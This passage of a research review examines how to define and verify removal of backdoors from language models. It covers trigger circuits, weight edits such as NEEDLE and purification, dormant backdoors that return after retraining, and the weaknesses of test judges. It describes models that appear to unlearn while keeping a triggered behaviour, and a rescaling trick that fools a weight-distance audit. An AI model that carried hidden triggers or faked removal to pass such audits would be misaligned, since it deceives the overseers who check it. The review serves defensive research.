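| Changes to the MLPs in 4 to 6 layers, and the corresponding changes to attention | Eliminated |
| None, but the MLP changes shuffled between layers | Persists |

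It made no difference whether the layers were at the beginning, middle or end of the network. The backdoor also persisted when the embeddings of the trigger's tokens stayed fixed, although Lamparth and Reuel had found changes to those embeddings important in their smaller models. Li and Kim infer that the MLPs store the association between trigger and behaviour, while attention amplifies the trigger's signal.

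The shuffling result is the most surprising, since training had fitted each change to its own layer. One possible explanation is that the changes all push the residual stream in roughly the same direction, so it matters little which layer the push comes from.

Li and Kim go further and conclude that activation in any single layer can carry through to the output. This is hard to reconcile with the limit of 12 layers, because after the changes in 12 layers are undone, any one of the other 20 should still be enough to keep the backdoor working. The results fit better if many layers contribute to the backdoor's activation and their total contribution has to reach a threshold. If the layers contributed equally, the backdoor would need about 21 of the 32 if attention also contributed, and 27 to 29 if it didn't. No single layer would be essential or sufficient. Attack success rates for different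 numbers of layers could test this, but Li and Kim report only whether the backdoor persisted.

### Resetting the parts that backdoors use

A defender who doesn't have the earlier weights can't directly undo the changes, so Li and Kim's purification method finds suspicious parts of the model by planting new backdoors. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes one on clean examples, and fine-tunes the other on the same examples plus versions with an invented trigger and a bad reply. Subtracting the weights of the first copy from those of the second gives a difference $\Delta_i$ that mostly reflects the invented backdoor, because any backdoor already in the model largely cancels out.

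The defender repeats this $N=6$ times with different triggers, replies and clean examples. Each unit $j$ in the MLPs then gets a score:

$$s_j=\frac1N\sum_{i}\lVert\Delta_{i,j}\rVert+\lambda\,\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<\ell}\max\{0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{\ell,j})\}$$

The first part measures how much the backdoors changed the unit, and the second measures whether they changed it in the same direction. The constant $\lambda$ is 0.01. The defender resets the highest-scoring units to random values, 3% of the units in the 7-billion-weight model and 8% in a 13-billion-weight one. The defender then repairs the model's fluency by fine-tuning it on about 200 clean examples.

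The table gives the attack success rates for the trigger "BadMagic", which made some models insult the user and others refuse to answer.

| Model and behaviour | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, insults | 59% | 60% | 3% |
| 13 billion weights, insults | 80% | 80% | 3% |
| 7 billion weights, refusals | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| 13 billion weights, refusals | 100% | 99% | 30% |

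The purified models remained useful. After losing its insult backdoor, the smaller model averaged 63.5% on eight standard tests, compared with 66.3% for a clean model. It scored 5.7 for conversation quality, compared with 6.3 for the clean model and 3.5 for the backdoored one.

The method works well in practice, but it is weaker evidence that backdoors share one mechanism. In a test on refusals, choosing units only by the size of the change gave an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than the 10.7% for the full score. Choosing them only by whether the changes agreed in direction across backdoors left the rate at 77%. Agreement between backdoors, the idea behind the method, therefore added little to the suppression, although it slightly helped preserve the model's general ability.

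Which parts mattered also depended on the behaviour and the model. Resetting units chosen by planting insult backdoors worked well against other triggers for insults, but it left the refusal backdoor working 84% of the time. In a model from the Mistral family, suppressing MLP units and two attention heads left an attack success rate of 53%, and the defender had to suppress eight heads to lower it to 8%. So attention's minor role in the Llama model may not be typical.

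The low rates also don't show that the association is gone. If the backdoor depends on many small contributions adding up to a threshold, resetting enough units would stop it but leave the remaining contributions in place.

### A trigger traced from input to output

Kulumba and colleagues' study of the French trigger gives the most complete map of a backdoor circuit in a language model of this size. The model splits the trigger's three Latin words into nine tokens.

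In roughly layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information from these tokens into the last token's list. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the total effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20% to 25%. When the team scrambled the nine tokens, none of the 128 tested heads had a noticeable effect, so the heads were responding to the trigger and not just to Latin fragments.

The signal persists through most of the remaining layers without any MLP adding to it. Kulumba and colleagues also trained linear classifiers, a simple kind of model, to tell French from English using the network's activations. The classifiers recognised ordinary French in every layer, but they missed the signal in the middle and later layers, where they labelled the triggered text as English. The team suggests that the signal runs at right angles to the direction that separates the two languages. This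 is tentative, because they also found that no stable direction separates the languages in those layers.

The MLP in the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. It accounted for about 63% of the total effect. Attention in layer 17 accounted for another 22%, but this estimate varied widely between prompts, and switching that attention off did not reliably suppress the trigger.

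All of this passes through the list at the last trigger token. When the team replaced that list in any single layer with a version corrupted by noise, the preference for French disappeared. When they used ordinary English words for the corruption instead, the preference fell by about 95%. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the lists at the other eight trigger tokens had little effect. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that there is no parallel route.

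The design of a transformer guarantees part of this result. The model calculates the next token from the last list only, so every behaviour has to pass through that list in the final layer. The result is more informative for the earlier layers, because later attention heads could have copied the information again from the trigger's other tokens. Corrupting the list can also make the model write nonsense, since the list carries everything else the model needs for the next token. The team didn't measure this damage systematically.

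They also tested the trigger with its three words in different orders.

| Word order | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.9% |
| Four other orders | 96.2% to 96.6% |
| Fully reversed | 69.8% |

Scrambling the tokens across word boundaries was far more disruptive, and the model then preferred French on only 12% of prompts. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the heads first assembling each word from its tokens and then adding the three results, where the order of addition doesn't matter. The circuit therefore responds to more inputs than the exact phrase the developers planted.

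### Parts that ordinary French and German also use

If a backdoor had its own components, a defender could delete them without affecting anything else. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Gaperon triggers have their own components in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. They looked for attention heads that made a French or German continuation more likely when the heads' outputs came from runs with the real trigger instead of a fake one. They then looked for heads that had the same effect when the outputs came from runs on ordinary French or German text instead of English.

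They compared the top ten heads from each search using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share $m$ heads, the index is $m/(20-m)$. The values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, so the lists shared three to six heads. In the 8-billion-weight model, two random lists would share about 0.1 heads on average. The same heads were active for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in these models, so the heads are not a product of the poisoning.

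Lasnier and colleagues then disabled the shared heads. In German, the model's predictions got worse after the trigger and after ordinary German text, so a defender who cut these heads to stop the trigger would also damage the model's German. In French, disabling them made almost no difference in the two larger models, even after the trigger. The team attributes this to redundant pathways that these models developed because they trained on so much French. If so, a defender could correctly identify heads that help the French trigger, delete them, and still have a working backdoor.

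The two studies also found different heads for the same trigger in the same model. In Lasnier and colleagues' results, the shared heads that stood out most for French in the 8-billion-weight model are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues located the heads that gather the trigger in layers 3 to 7, and found no important contribution from attention after layer 17. Unlike Kulumba and colleagues, Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers instead of noise, averaged each head's output over many prompts, and measured the probability of the first token of a particular continuation. Both results may be right about what was measured, but a definition that requires "the circuit" to be gone would have to specify which method is used to identify it.

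### Detecting the trigger and controlling the behaviour

Antoun and colleagues looked for directions instead of components, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates a model's internal state $x$ as a sum of a few directions $d_j$ from a large dictionary:

$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset, and most of the strengths $h_j$ are zero for any given token. To disable a feature, the researcher sets its strength to zero and lets the model continue from the altered $\hat x$.

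In layer 15 of Gaperon-8B, the team found features in the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream that were active almost exclusively on triggered prompts. Disabling the attention or MLP features lowered the rate of language switching by at most four percentage points. Disabling the residual stream features cut the rate from 82% to 3% for French and from 92% to 0% for German. The model then went back to English on 89% of the prompts with the French trigger and 97% of those with the German one.

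A feature can therefore indicate the trigger perfectly even if disabling the feature doesn't stop the trigger from working. The team also found features in the last layer that were associated with French output. Disabling these left the French trigger working, at 77% compared with 71% before, probably because they only reflect output that the model has already determined.

The figures for the successful interventions come from the best of several autoencoders. An autoencoder's approximation can disrupt the model by itself. With two of the other autoencoders for the residual stream, it stopped the French trigger before the team had disabled anything. About 1% of the training data for these autoencoders contained triggers, so a defender would have to know the trigger to copy the method. The interventions never changed the model's weights. The autoencoder alters the internal state each time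 the model runs, and without it the backdoor works as before.

### Redundancy, distribution and superposition

These studies describe several reasons a mechanism can be hard to identify. A redundant mechanism has more parts than it needs and still works after losing some. In a distributed mechanism, many parts each contribute a little. In superposition, the directions that represent features overlap.

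| | Redundancy | Distribution | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamparth and Reuel | Unclear: losing one MLP weakens the backdoor | Yes, over early MLPs in the larger model | Not tested |
| Li and Kim | Yes: the backdoor survives the loss of changes in up to 11 consecutive layers | Yes, over the MLPs of many layers | Not tested |
| Kulumba and colleagues | None found between token positions | Yes, over early attention heads | Not tested |
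| Lasnier and colleagues | Suggested for French | Limited: about ten heads stand out | Not tested |
| Antoun and colleagues | Little sign of it in the layer-15 features | Little: one feature often accounts for most of the effect | Possible, but not shown |

None of them directly demonstrates superposition. Antoun and colleagues' dictionary had 32,768 directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions had to overlap, but that overlap follows from the dictionary size the researchers chose. Lasnier and colleagues showed that triggers and ordinary language share heads, but a head can serve both without superposition if both need the same output from it.

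The results on distribution can be partly reconciled, because many heads or MLPs can write to the same direction in the residual stream. A mechanism can therefore be spread over many components while its signal is concentrated in one direction. In Antoun and colleagues' best layer-15 run for German, disabling the most effective feature lowered the switching rate by 90 percentage points, and disabling all the selected features lowered it by 92.

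### What causal tests can establish

The best argument for a mechanism-based definition is that the trigger's signal is concentrated. A defender may not need to find every component if they all act through one direction or one place. Disabling a few features cuts the French rate from 82% to 3% and returns the model to English, so those features very probably carried the trigger's signal. The controls with scrambled tokens support the same conclusion for the attention heads.

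Understanding the mechanism can also help a defender deal with inputs that nobody has tested. A defender who tried only the exact Latin phrase would not learn that its words also activate the backdoor in other orders, but knowing the circuit would give them a reason to expect it. In some of Antoun and colleagues' autoencoders, the feature that best detected the French trigger also best detected the German one. If several triggers depend on the same feature, a defender who found it through one of them could disrupt the others too.

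But a bottleneck in the model's internal state may not be a bottleneck in its weights. The French signal passes through the list at the last trigger token, but the model uses the same weights at every token, so no weights belong only to that position. To cut the route permanently, a defender would have to edit the many heads that write the signal or the last MLP, which also produces ordinary French. A defender might be able to edit the weights so that no component can write to the trigger's direction, but the autoencoder experiments didn't test this.

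### Which part would have to go?

A strict version of the definition would require removing every component that helped carry out the backdoor. For the French trigger, this would include the last layer's MLP, and the model would lose much of its ability to write French. A Gaperon model trained without triggers would presumably also have an MLP that produces French and heads that can assemble Latin words, so even that model would contain most of these components.

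A trigger may work entirely through components that the model also uses for ordinary text. A definition that instead required the loss of only those components that serve no other purpose would count such a backdoor as removed while it still worked.

Li and Kim's account suggests a more sensible target for removal, the association between the trigger and the behaviour. They point out that even a clean model can recognise the trigger's words, so the backdoor lies in that association. On this view, the model can still recognise Latin and write French, as long as nothing connects the phrase to the switch. Cutting one link is enough if every route from the phrase to the switch passes through it, but if the routes are redundant, the defender has to cut all of them.

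This still leaves the question of what counts as a cut. In the postage model $wx+vt$, the attacker's discount for starred parcels came from the weight $v=-1$. A defender could set $v$ to zero. Or the defender could leave $v$ alone and add a second weight $u=1$ for the star, so that the model becomes

$$wx+vt+ut$$

Both repairs give the same prediction for every parcel. The first removes the attacker's weight, while the second leaves it in place and cancels it out with another weight. A mechanism-based definition should distinguish them, because the second repair is a block like the one in the shop's model.

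The distinction is easy to make here because the model has few weights and each has an obvious meaning. In a language model, nobody has a list of the attacker's weights, and the association may consist of small changes to thousands of weights that also serve other functions. The two repairs still differ in practice, because resetting $u$ to zero restores the discount in the second model, whereas no weight in the first model can be reset to zero to restore it. Altering the model further and checking whether the backdoor returns is therefore one way to tell a block from a cut without first deciding which parts make up the circuit.

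## Can a measurement on weights or activations show removal?

A defender who can't identify the parts of a backdoor's circuit could instead compare whole models. The simplest comparison is the distance between the repaired model's weights and a clean model's. A small enough distance would be a poor definition of removal, because models with distant weights can compute the same function, and models with very close weights can respond differently to the trigger.

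### Far apart with the same function, close together with a different one

A ReLU unit, a common component of neural networks, adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Suppose a unit has no bias and a single input $x$, with an input weight of 2, and the next layer multiplies its output by 3. The unit contributes $3\times 2x=6x$ when $x$ is positive. With an input weight of 20 and an output weight of 0.3, it still contributes $6x$. The two pairs of weights, $(2,\,3)$ and $(20,\,0.3)$, compute the same function but are about 18.2 apart. Any pair $(2c,\,3/c)$ with positive $c$ computes that function too, so weights that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart.

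Reordering the units in a layer, with each unit keeping its incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the function unchanged (permutation symmetry). A layer of 100 units has about $10^{158}$ equivalent orderings, so the weights of two clean models trained from different starting points may be far apart partly because different units do the same job in each model. One could first find the ordering and scaling that bring the two models closest together, then measure the distance.

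That wouldn't help when two units have nearly the same weights but behave differently. Suppose a unit's weighted inputs add up to 2 when the trigger is present and to at most 1 otherwise, and its output weight is 1,000. With a bias of −1.99, the trigger produces an output of $1{,}000\times 0.01=10$. With a bias of −2.01, the total is negative even when the trigger is present, so the output is always 0. The weights differ by only 0.02, so a distance limit above 0.02 would accept the unit with the backdoor, while any limit below 18.2 would reject the harmless rescaled unit.

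Distance from a clean model therefore can't define removal. Other measurements could still help a defender edit a model or predict whether a backdoor will return.

### Removing a direction from the weights

One open possibility was to edit a model so that none of its components can write to the trigger's direction in the residual stream. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, present a method of this kind called NEEDLE. The defender has to know the trigger. For each layer, the defender averages the residual stream over replies to prompts with the trigger and over replies to prompts without it. The difference between the averages, after some adjustment, gives a backdoor direction $b$ of length 1. The defender then edits the matrices $W$ through which attention and the MLP write to the residual stream, so that the new matrices satisfy

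$$b^\top W'=0$$

Whatever an edited matrix receives as input, its output then has no component along $b$.

Simply deleting $b$ made the models less safe, because it overlaps with directions that help them refuse harmful requests. In one test on a Gemma model, the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore preserves four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix $R$. It changes the weights only along $u=(I-RR^\top)b$, the part of $b$ at right angles to all four:

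$$W'=W-\frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

A further correction compensates for edits in earlier layers. With both steps, harmful responses rose by about 6 points in the same test.

Kim and colleagues made six backdoored versions each of Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, two language models with about 4 billion weights each. Some versions insulted the user, some refused to answer, and some inserted a secret key into computer code. The table gives average results. Capability loss is the relative fall in scores on standard tests, so a negative figure means an improvement.

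| Defence | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen | Capability loss, Gemma | Capability loss, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| NEEDLE | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69% | 65% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| The same, with the trigger inserted | 29% | 30% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW, which keeps activations similar from layer to layer | 5.0% | 63% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
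| Li and Kim's purification | 38% | 28% | −1.6% | −3.9% |

NEEDLE had the lowest average attack success rate for both models, but the results varied between backdoors. It reduced the rate to 0% for all the code backdoors. The best alternatives left these working 74% and 33% of the time in Qwen, depending on the trigger, but only 2.5% and 0% of the time in Gemma. The refusal backdoors were harder to remove, and one still worked 15.5% of the time in Qwen after NEEDLE. Fine-tuning with the trigger inserted reduced that backdoor's success rate to 0.5%, without imposing any condition on the weights.

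The edited matrices satisfied $b^\top W'=0$ in every case, so this condition can't define removal. One reason is that it applies only to the edited layers, 12 to 34, so earlier layers can still write along $b$. Editing all the layers of a Gemma model lowered the success rate of an insult backdoor from 3% to 0%, but raised the capability loss from 0.2% to 4%.

The formula also allows the condition to hold by cancellation. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the refusal direction is $(1,\,0)$ and $b=(0.6,\,0.8)$. A component that writes $(3,\,4)$ before the edit writes $(3,\,-2.25)$ afterwards. Its total along $b$ is now $0.6\times3-0.8\times2.25=0$, but it still writes 3 along the refusal direction. Similarly, in the postage model, a second weight cancelled out the attacker's discount. The example also fits Kim and colleagues' explanation of the refusal backdoors, that the trigger's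 signal largely coincides with the refusal behaviour that NEEDLE preserves.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, treat a backdoor as a direction in the space of weights instead of activations. They worked with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. The defender takes the backdoored weights $\theta_b$ and fine-tunes them on 2,000 more triggered images with the attacker's chosen label. This gives new weights $\theta_{b+t}$. The difference between the two sets of weights should point towards a stronger backdoor, so the defender moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

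$$\hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\,(\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how far to move. The experiments covered three image data sets with three kinds of trigger: a small patch, noise over the whole image and a slight warping. The edit reduced attack success rates from between 91% and 100% to between 0% and 2%, and the models kept about 95% to 99% of their accuracy on clean images.

The team attributes this to a separation in the weights between the backdoor and the ordinary task. One piece of evidence is that a weight difference calculated from a model trained on ImageNet also worked against the same trigger in models trained on other data sets, even when the trigger led to a different label. All these models started from the same pretrained CLIP weights. This probably matters, because subtracting one network's weight changes from another makes little sense if their units are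 in different orders.

But the difference between the two sets of weights doesn't determine how far to move, so the team finds $\alpha$ by trying different values. In the analysis meant to show the separation, they choose the value that brings the attack success rate to zero and count whatever remains of the original fine-tuning as the clean part. The trigger vector in this analysis is therefore partly defined by when the trigger stops working, so it can't serve as an independent test of whether the edit succeeded.

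### Comparing one removal with another

In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, training a model to ignore one trigger sometimes disabled other triggers too. To explain which ones, they measured how much each attention head and MLP changed during a removal.

Take the French trigger as an example. For each component $\ell$, let $d_F(\ell)$ be the average change in its output, on prompts with the French trigger, after the French backdoor's own removal. Let $d_r(\ell)$ be the average change on the same prompts after some other removal $r$. The Cross Activation Shift Distance between the two removals is

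$$\sum_\ell\big|d_r(\ell)-d_F(\ell)\big|$$

In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, the French trigger kept working through the early steps of the other removals, while their distance from the French backdoor's own removal was high. The trigger's success rate then fell sharply in the runs that came close enough. The removals that suppressed the trigger ended with a distance below 300.

The pattern held for most of the backdoors. Bouger and colleagues calculated Spearman correlations, which equal 1 when two quantities rank the cases in the same order. The correlation between distance and remaining attack success averaged 0.88 to 0.95 in four Llama and Qwen models, and was 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. These figures may overstate the relationship, because each removal run contributes many points. If both quantities fall during training, they will be correlated within the run whether or not one explains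 the other.

The distance compares only how much each component changed, so two removals could shift the same head by the same amount in different directions and have a distance of zero. The critical distance also varied, and in Gaperon-8B it was higher for the language triggers, which the developers planted during pretraining, than for the triggers Bouger and colleagues added later.

A defender can't use this measurement to find out whether an unknown backdoor is gone. Calculating it for the French trigger requires knowing the trigger and having already removed its backdoor once, for comparison. Bouger and colleagues count that reference removal as successful because the trigger stopped working. The measurement does help to explain why removing one backdoor affects another.

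### Predicting whether a backdoor returns

A test of the trigger can't distinguish two models that compute the same function, but the models may still respond differently to more training. If a ReLU unit has weights $a$ and $b$, a small step of gradient descent changes their product in proportion to $a^2+b^2$. The weights $(2,\,3)$ and $(20,\,0.3)$ have the same product, but $a^2+b^2$ is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. The same training example changes the second unit's function about 31 times as much. So weights could in principle help predict whether a backdoor will return, even when present behaviour doesn't.

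Two 2024 studies of image classifiers made this question pressing. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* applied five defences and then retrained the models for five epochs on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. After two of the strongest defences, the attack success rate went back up to about 82% and 85%. It stayed low in models that had never had a backdoor and after "exact purification", in which the defender knows the trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. In one set of tests, retraining raised the average rate after exact purification only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

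To find out why, the team mixed the backdoored weights $W_0$ with the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W(t)=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1$$

With the ordinary defences, the success rate rose above 20% once the mixture was more than half backdoored. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80% of the mixture. The team describes the models as lying in separate regions with a barrier between them. But the success rate has to change somewhere along the line, because the trigger works at only one end, so where it changes is more informative than the fact that it does.

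*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* reported in 2020 that paths between models, with a little clean data, could be used to repair backdoored networks. The 2024 team designed a new defence that computes its updates at a point partway along the line from the repaired model back to the backdoored one, which pushes the repaired model further away. The backdoor's average success rate after retraining was below 5% in most of their tests on CIFAR-10.

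Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared activations instead of weights. They picked out the units most affected by the trigger in the backdoored model, and measured how similar the activations of these units were in different models. Let $S_D^{(l)}$ be the similarity between the defended and backdoored models in layer $l$, and $S_C^{(l)}$ the similarity between a clean model and the backdoored one. Their "backdoor existence coefficient" over $N$ layers is

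$$\frac1N\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_D^{(l)}-S_C^{(l)}}{1-S_C^{(l)}}$$

Zhu and colleagues measure whether a backdoor is still present in a model with a "backdoor existence coefficient", which is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. The coefficient remained high after several defences, even when the attack success rate was almost zero. They conclude that the backdoors were dormant.

The coefficient may be high partly because the defended model started as the backdoored one. Its units are therefore in the same order and probably still have similar functions. In a separately trained clean network, the units in the same positions may have entirely different functions, which would lower $S_C^{(l)}$ and raise the coefficient. Zhu and colleagues provide stronger evidence for dormant backdoors, since they made the triggers work again by altering them slightly, without changing the defended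 models.

Later work looked for a measurement that could predict recovery. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied deleted training examples, not backdoors, which let them compare each result with a model retrained without those examples. In one experiment, they tried to make an image classifier forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The retrained model classified about half of these pictures correctly, and several unlearning methods produced similar accuracy. Further training on only the other images raised the unlearned models' accuracy on the 500 pictures to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed at about half.

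The methods that moved the weights further from the original model generally resisted this recovery better. The team also checked whether accuracy fell along the straight line between the original and unlearned models, but found that distance predicted resistance better. A method designed to create such a fall did so, but it moved the weights relatively little and resisted recovery less than methods that moved them further. Adding random noise to every weight and then fine-tuning on the remaining images worked well, though the most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

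Distance was a much worse predictor for language models. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights. Two methods moved the larger model's weights by almost the same distance, 1.49 and 1.51. After the resulting models were retrained on a mixture of forgotten and other data, their scores for reproducing forgotten text rose by 0.70 for one method and 0.20 for the other.

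Over 30 unlearned models, the correlation between distance and the amount recovered was −0.36, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The team's own measure reached −0.78. It asks whether an edit changed weights that matter more for the forgotten data than for the rest. For a weight $W_{ij}$ with input $j$, they define its importance to the forgotten data as

$$F_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon}$$

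where $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ measure how active the input is on the forgotten and the remaining data, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Importance to the remaining data has the same form with $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ swapped. The score is higher when the edit is concentrated on weights of the first kind and lower when it falls on the second.

There is good reason to expect this to work because, as in the parcel model, training can't change a weight whose input is always zero on the training data, so it can't undo a repair to that weight. The argument is weaker if the attacker can also train on the forgotten data, though the score reached −0.78 in this harder test.

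The measure separates pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, from methods that change many weights slightly. It is less reliable at ranking methods within the second group. Chen and colleagues designed one of the pruning methods around the same principle as the measure, but excluding that method weakened the correlation only to −0.74. Nobody has shown that the measure predicts whether a backdoor will return. Calculating it for a backdoor would presumably require prompts containing the trigger in place of the forgotten data.

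The two measures lead to different predictions about NEEDLE, which makes the smallest weight change that meets its conditions. By distance alone, its repairs should be easy to undo. By Chen and colleagues' reasoning, they could be fairly durable if the edited weights matter mainly for triggered prompts. Retraining the edited models would help decide between these predictions, but none of the five measures in Kim and colleagues' comparison involves further training.

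### What a weight difference can reveal

Comparing weights can also help show what an edit did. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) subtract a base model's weights from those of its fine-tuned version and find the top singular vectors of the difference, which are its strongest directions. These directions corresponded to behaviours the model had newly acquired. Zhong and Raghunathan could detect those behaviours without the training data by checking how closely the model's activations lined up with the directions.

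The method also worked on models that had supposedly unlearned a topic. It detected when such a model was dealing with the erased topic with up to 95.42% accuracy, and the researchers could steer the model to recover the "unlearned" information. An edit can therefore leave a clear record of what it was meant to erase. For a backdoor, this could help an auditor discover what a repair had targeted. But an auditor can't conclude from a strong direction in the weight difference that the backdoor survives, since a thorough repair changes the weights too. Zhong and Raghunathan showed that the unlearning was incomplete by recovering the information.

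### Measurement and test

The studies all rely on tests of behaviour to find out whether an edit worked or would last.

| Study | Measurement | What it requires | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Output along the backdoor direction | The trigger | Attack success rate |
| Abdelraheem and colleagues | Weight change from strengthening the backdoor | The trigger or an estimate of it | Attack success rate |
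| Bouger and colleagues | Difference between two removals' activation changes | The trigger and its own removal | Attack success rate |
| Zhu and colleagues | Similarity to the backdoored model's activations | The trigger, the backdoored model and a clean model | Attack success with an altered trigger |
| *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* | Attack success along the line to the backdoored model | The backdoored model and triggered images | Attack success after retraining |
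| Siddiqui and colleagues | Distance from the original weights | The original model | Accuracy on deleted images after retraining |
| Chen and colleagues | Concentration of the edit on relevant weights | The original model and samples of both kinds of data | Recovery of forgotten text after retraining |

When a measurement and a test disagree, the researchers rely on the test. Kim and colleagues report that a refusal backdoor still worked 15.5% of the time, even though the edited weights met their condition exactly. That condition and the trigger vector describe particular edits. Chen and colleagues' score is closer to a predictor because researchers can calculate it before any retraining. However, the evidence for it comes from forgotten text, and researchers could only establish its accuracy by retraining the models.

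A predictor can also stop working once people have a reason to aim for a good score. Suppose a regulator accepted a large distance from the backdoored weights as proof of removal. The MLPs in Llama models don't use ReLU units, but they allow the same rescaling because each unit's output is proportional to one set of its incoming weights. An owner could pass this test by multiplying those weights by 1,000 and dividing the outgoing weights by 1,000. Apart from rounding, the model would respond to every prompt as before, including those with the trigger.

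## If removal is defined by behaviour, which tests must the definition name?

Researchers already judge their repairs by testing behaviour, so removal could be defined as passing those tests. But "the trigger no longer works" is too vague to be a test. Two people could apply it to the same model and disagree because they tried different prompts, counted different replies as failures, or because only one of them trained the model further before testing it.

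A complete definition has several parts. Let $S$ be the object under test and $C$ a comparison model. The tester may apply any treatment $t$ from an agreed list $T$, such as fine-tuning on certain data, and the list includes doing nothing. $K$ is a set of triggers and $D$ a distribution of prompts. A judge $J$ marks each reply as showing the behaviour ($J=1$) or not ($J=0$). The failure rate of a model $M$ with trigger $k$ is then

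$$F(M,k)=\Pr_{x\sim D,\;y\sim M(\cdot\mid x\oplus k)}[\,J(x,y)=1\,]$$

The backdoor counts as removed if, for every treatment $t$ in $T$ and every trigger $k$ in $K$,

$$F(t(S),k)\;\le\;F(t(C),k)+\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, the largest excess over the comparison model that the definition tolerates.

In the shop's test, $K$ contained only the phrase "silver kettle", $J$ was a check for the fraudulent link, and the only option in $T$ was to leave the model unchanged. The shop had no comparison model and in effect assumed that a clean model would never give the link. Its model passed but would have failed if $T$ had also included a little training on unrelated text.

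### Deciding which replies count

The choice of judge can reverse the verdict on the same replies. *Backdoor Attribution* proposed two ways to switch off a backdoor in a language model. One disables the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other adds up those heads' average outputs on triggered prompts and subtracts the result, the "backdoor vector", from the model's internal state at one layer. In one test, a statement that the current year is 2024 triggered a fixed sentence of refusal. The attack counted as successful only if the reply contained that exact sentence.

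A 2026 replication with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got broadly similar results with this measure. In the same study, sorting the replies into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals made both methods look much worse.

| Model and method | Backdoor removed, by exact wording | Backdoor removed, by type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, heads disabled | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, vector subtracted | 95% | 46% |
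| Qwen, vector subtracted | 75% | 28% |

Exact matching misses reworded refusals. With 32 heads disabled, Llama often began its refusal with "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry", and exact matching counted this as removal of the backdoor. After the vector was subtracted in layer 20, one reworded refusal made up 69.5% of Llama's replies. Layer 20 had scored best under exact matching, but subtracting the vector in layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers.

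The judge in the replication was a language model, Gemini 3 Flash. In a check of 280 replies, it classified 95.4% correctly, about as many as the person checking it. That is accurate enough to show that a success rate of 95% is really closer to 46%, but not to confirm a failure rate below 0.1%. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies would report about 30 failures in 3,000 replies from a clean model. If a judge missed half of the real failures, a clean result could hide a failure rate twice as high as it could with a judge that missed none.

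### Choosing the inputs

Suppose a tester samples 3,000 ordinary prompts and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on at most about 0.1% of prompts drawn in the same way.

An attacker doesn't choose prompts the way ordinary users do. Suppose the trigger is one particular sequence of nine tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows $50{,}000^9$, or about $2\times10^{42}$, sequences. If ordinary users never type the trigger, the failure rate on their prompts can be zero even though the backdoor works whenever the attacker uses it. Even if the trigger turned up in one ordinary prompt in ten million, a sample of 3,000 prompts would have only a 0.03% chance of including it.

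Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting to Forget*, showed that a test without the trigger can be misleading. They took a language model that could recite passages from certain books and trained it to forget them, except when a trigger was present. The table shows verbatim recall scores for this model, the original model, and a model that had unlearned the passages normally.

| Model | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
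|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.70 | 99.70 |
| Normally unlearned | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unlearned with a backdoor | 0.02 | 90.71 |

An auditor who tested only ordinary prompts would have seen scores of 0.00 and 0.02 for the last two models and had no reason to prefer either.

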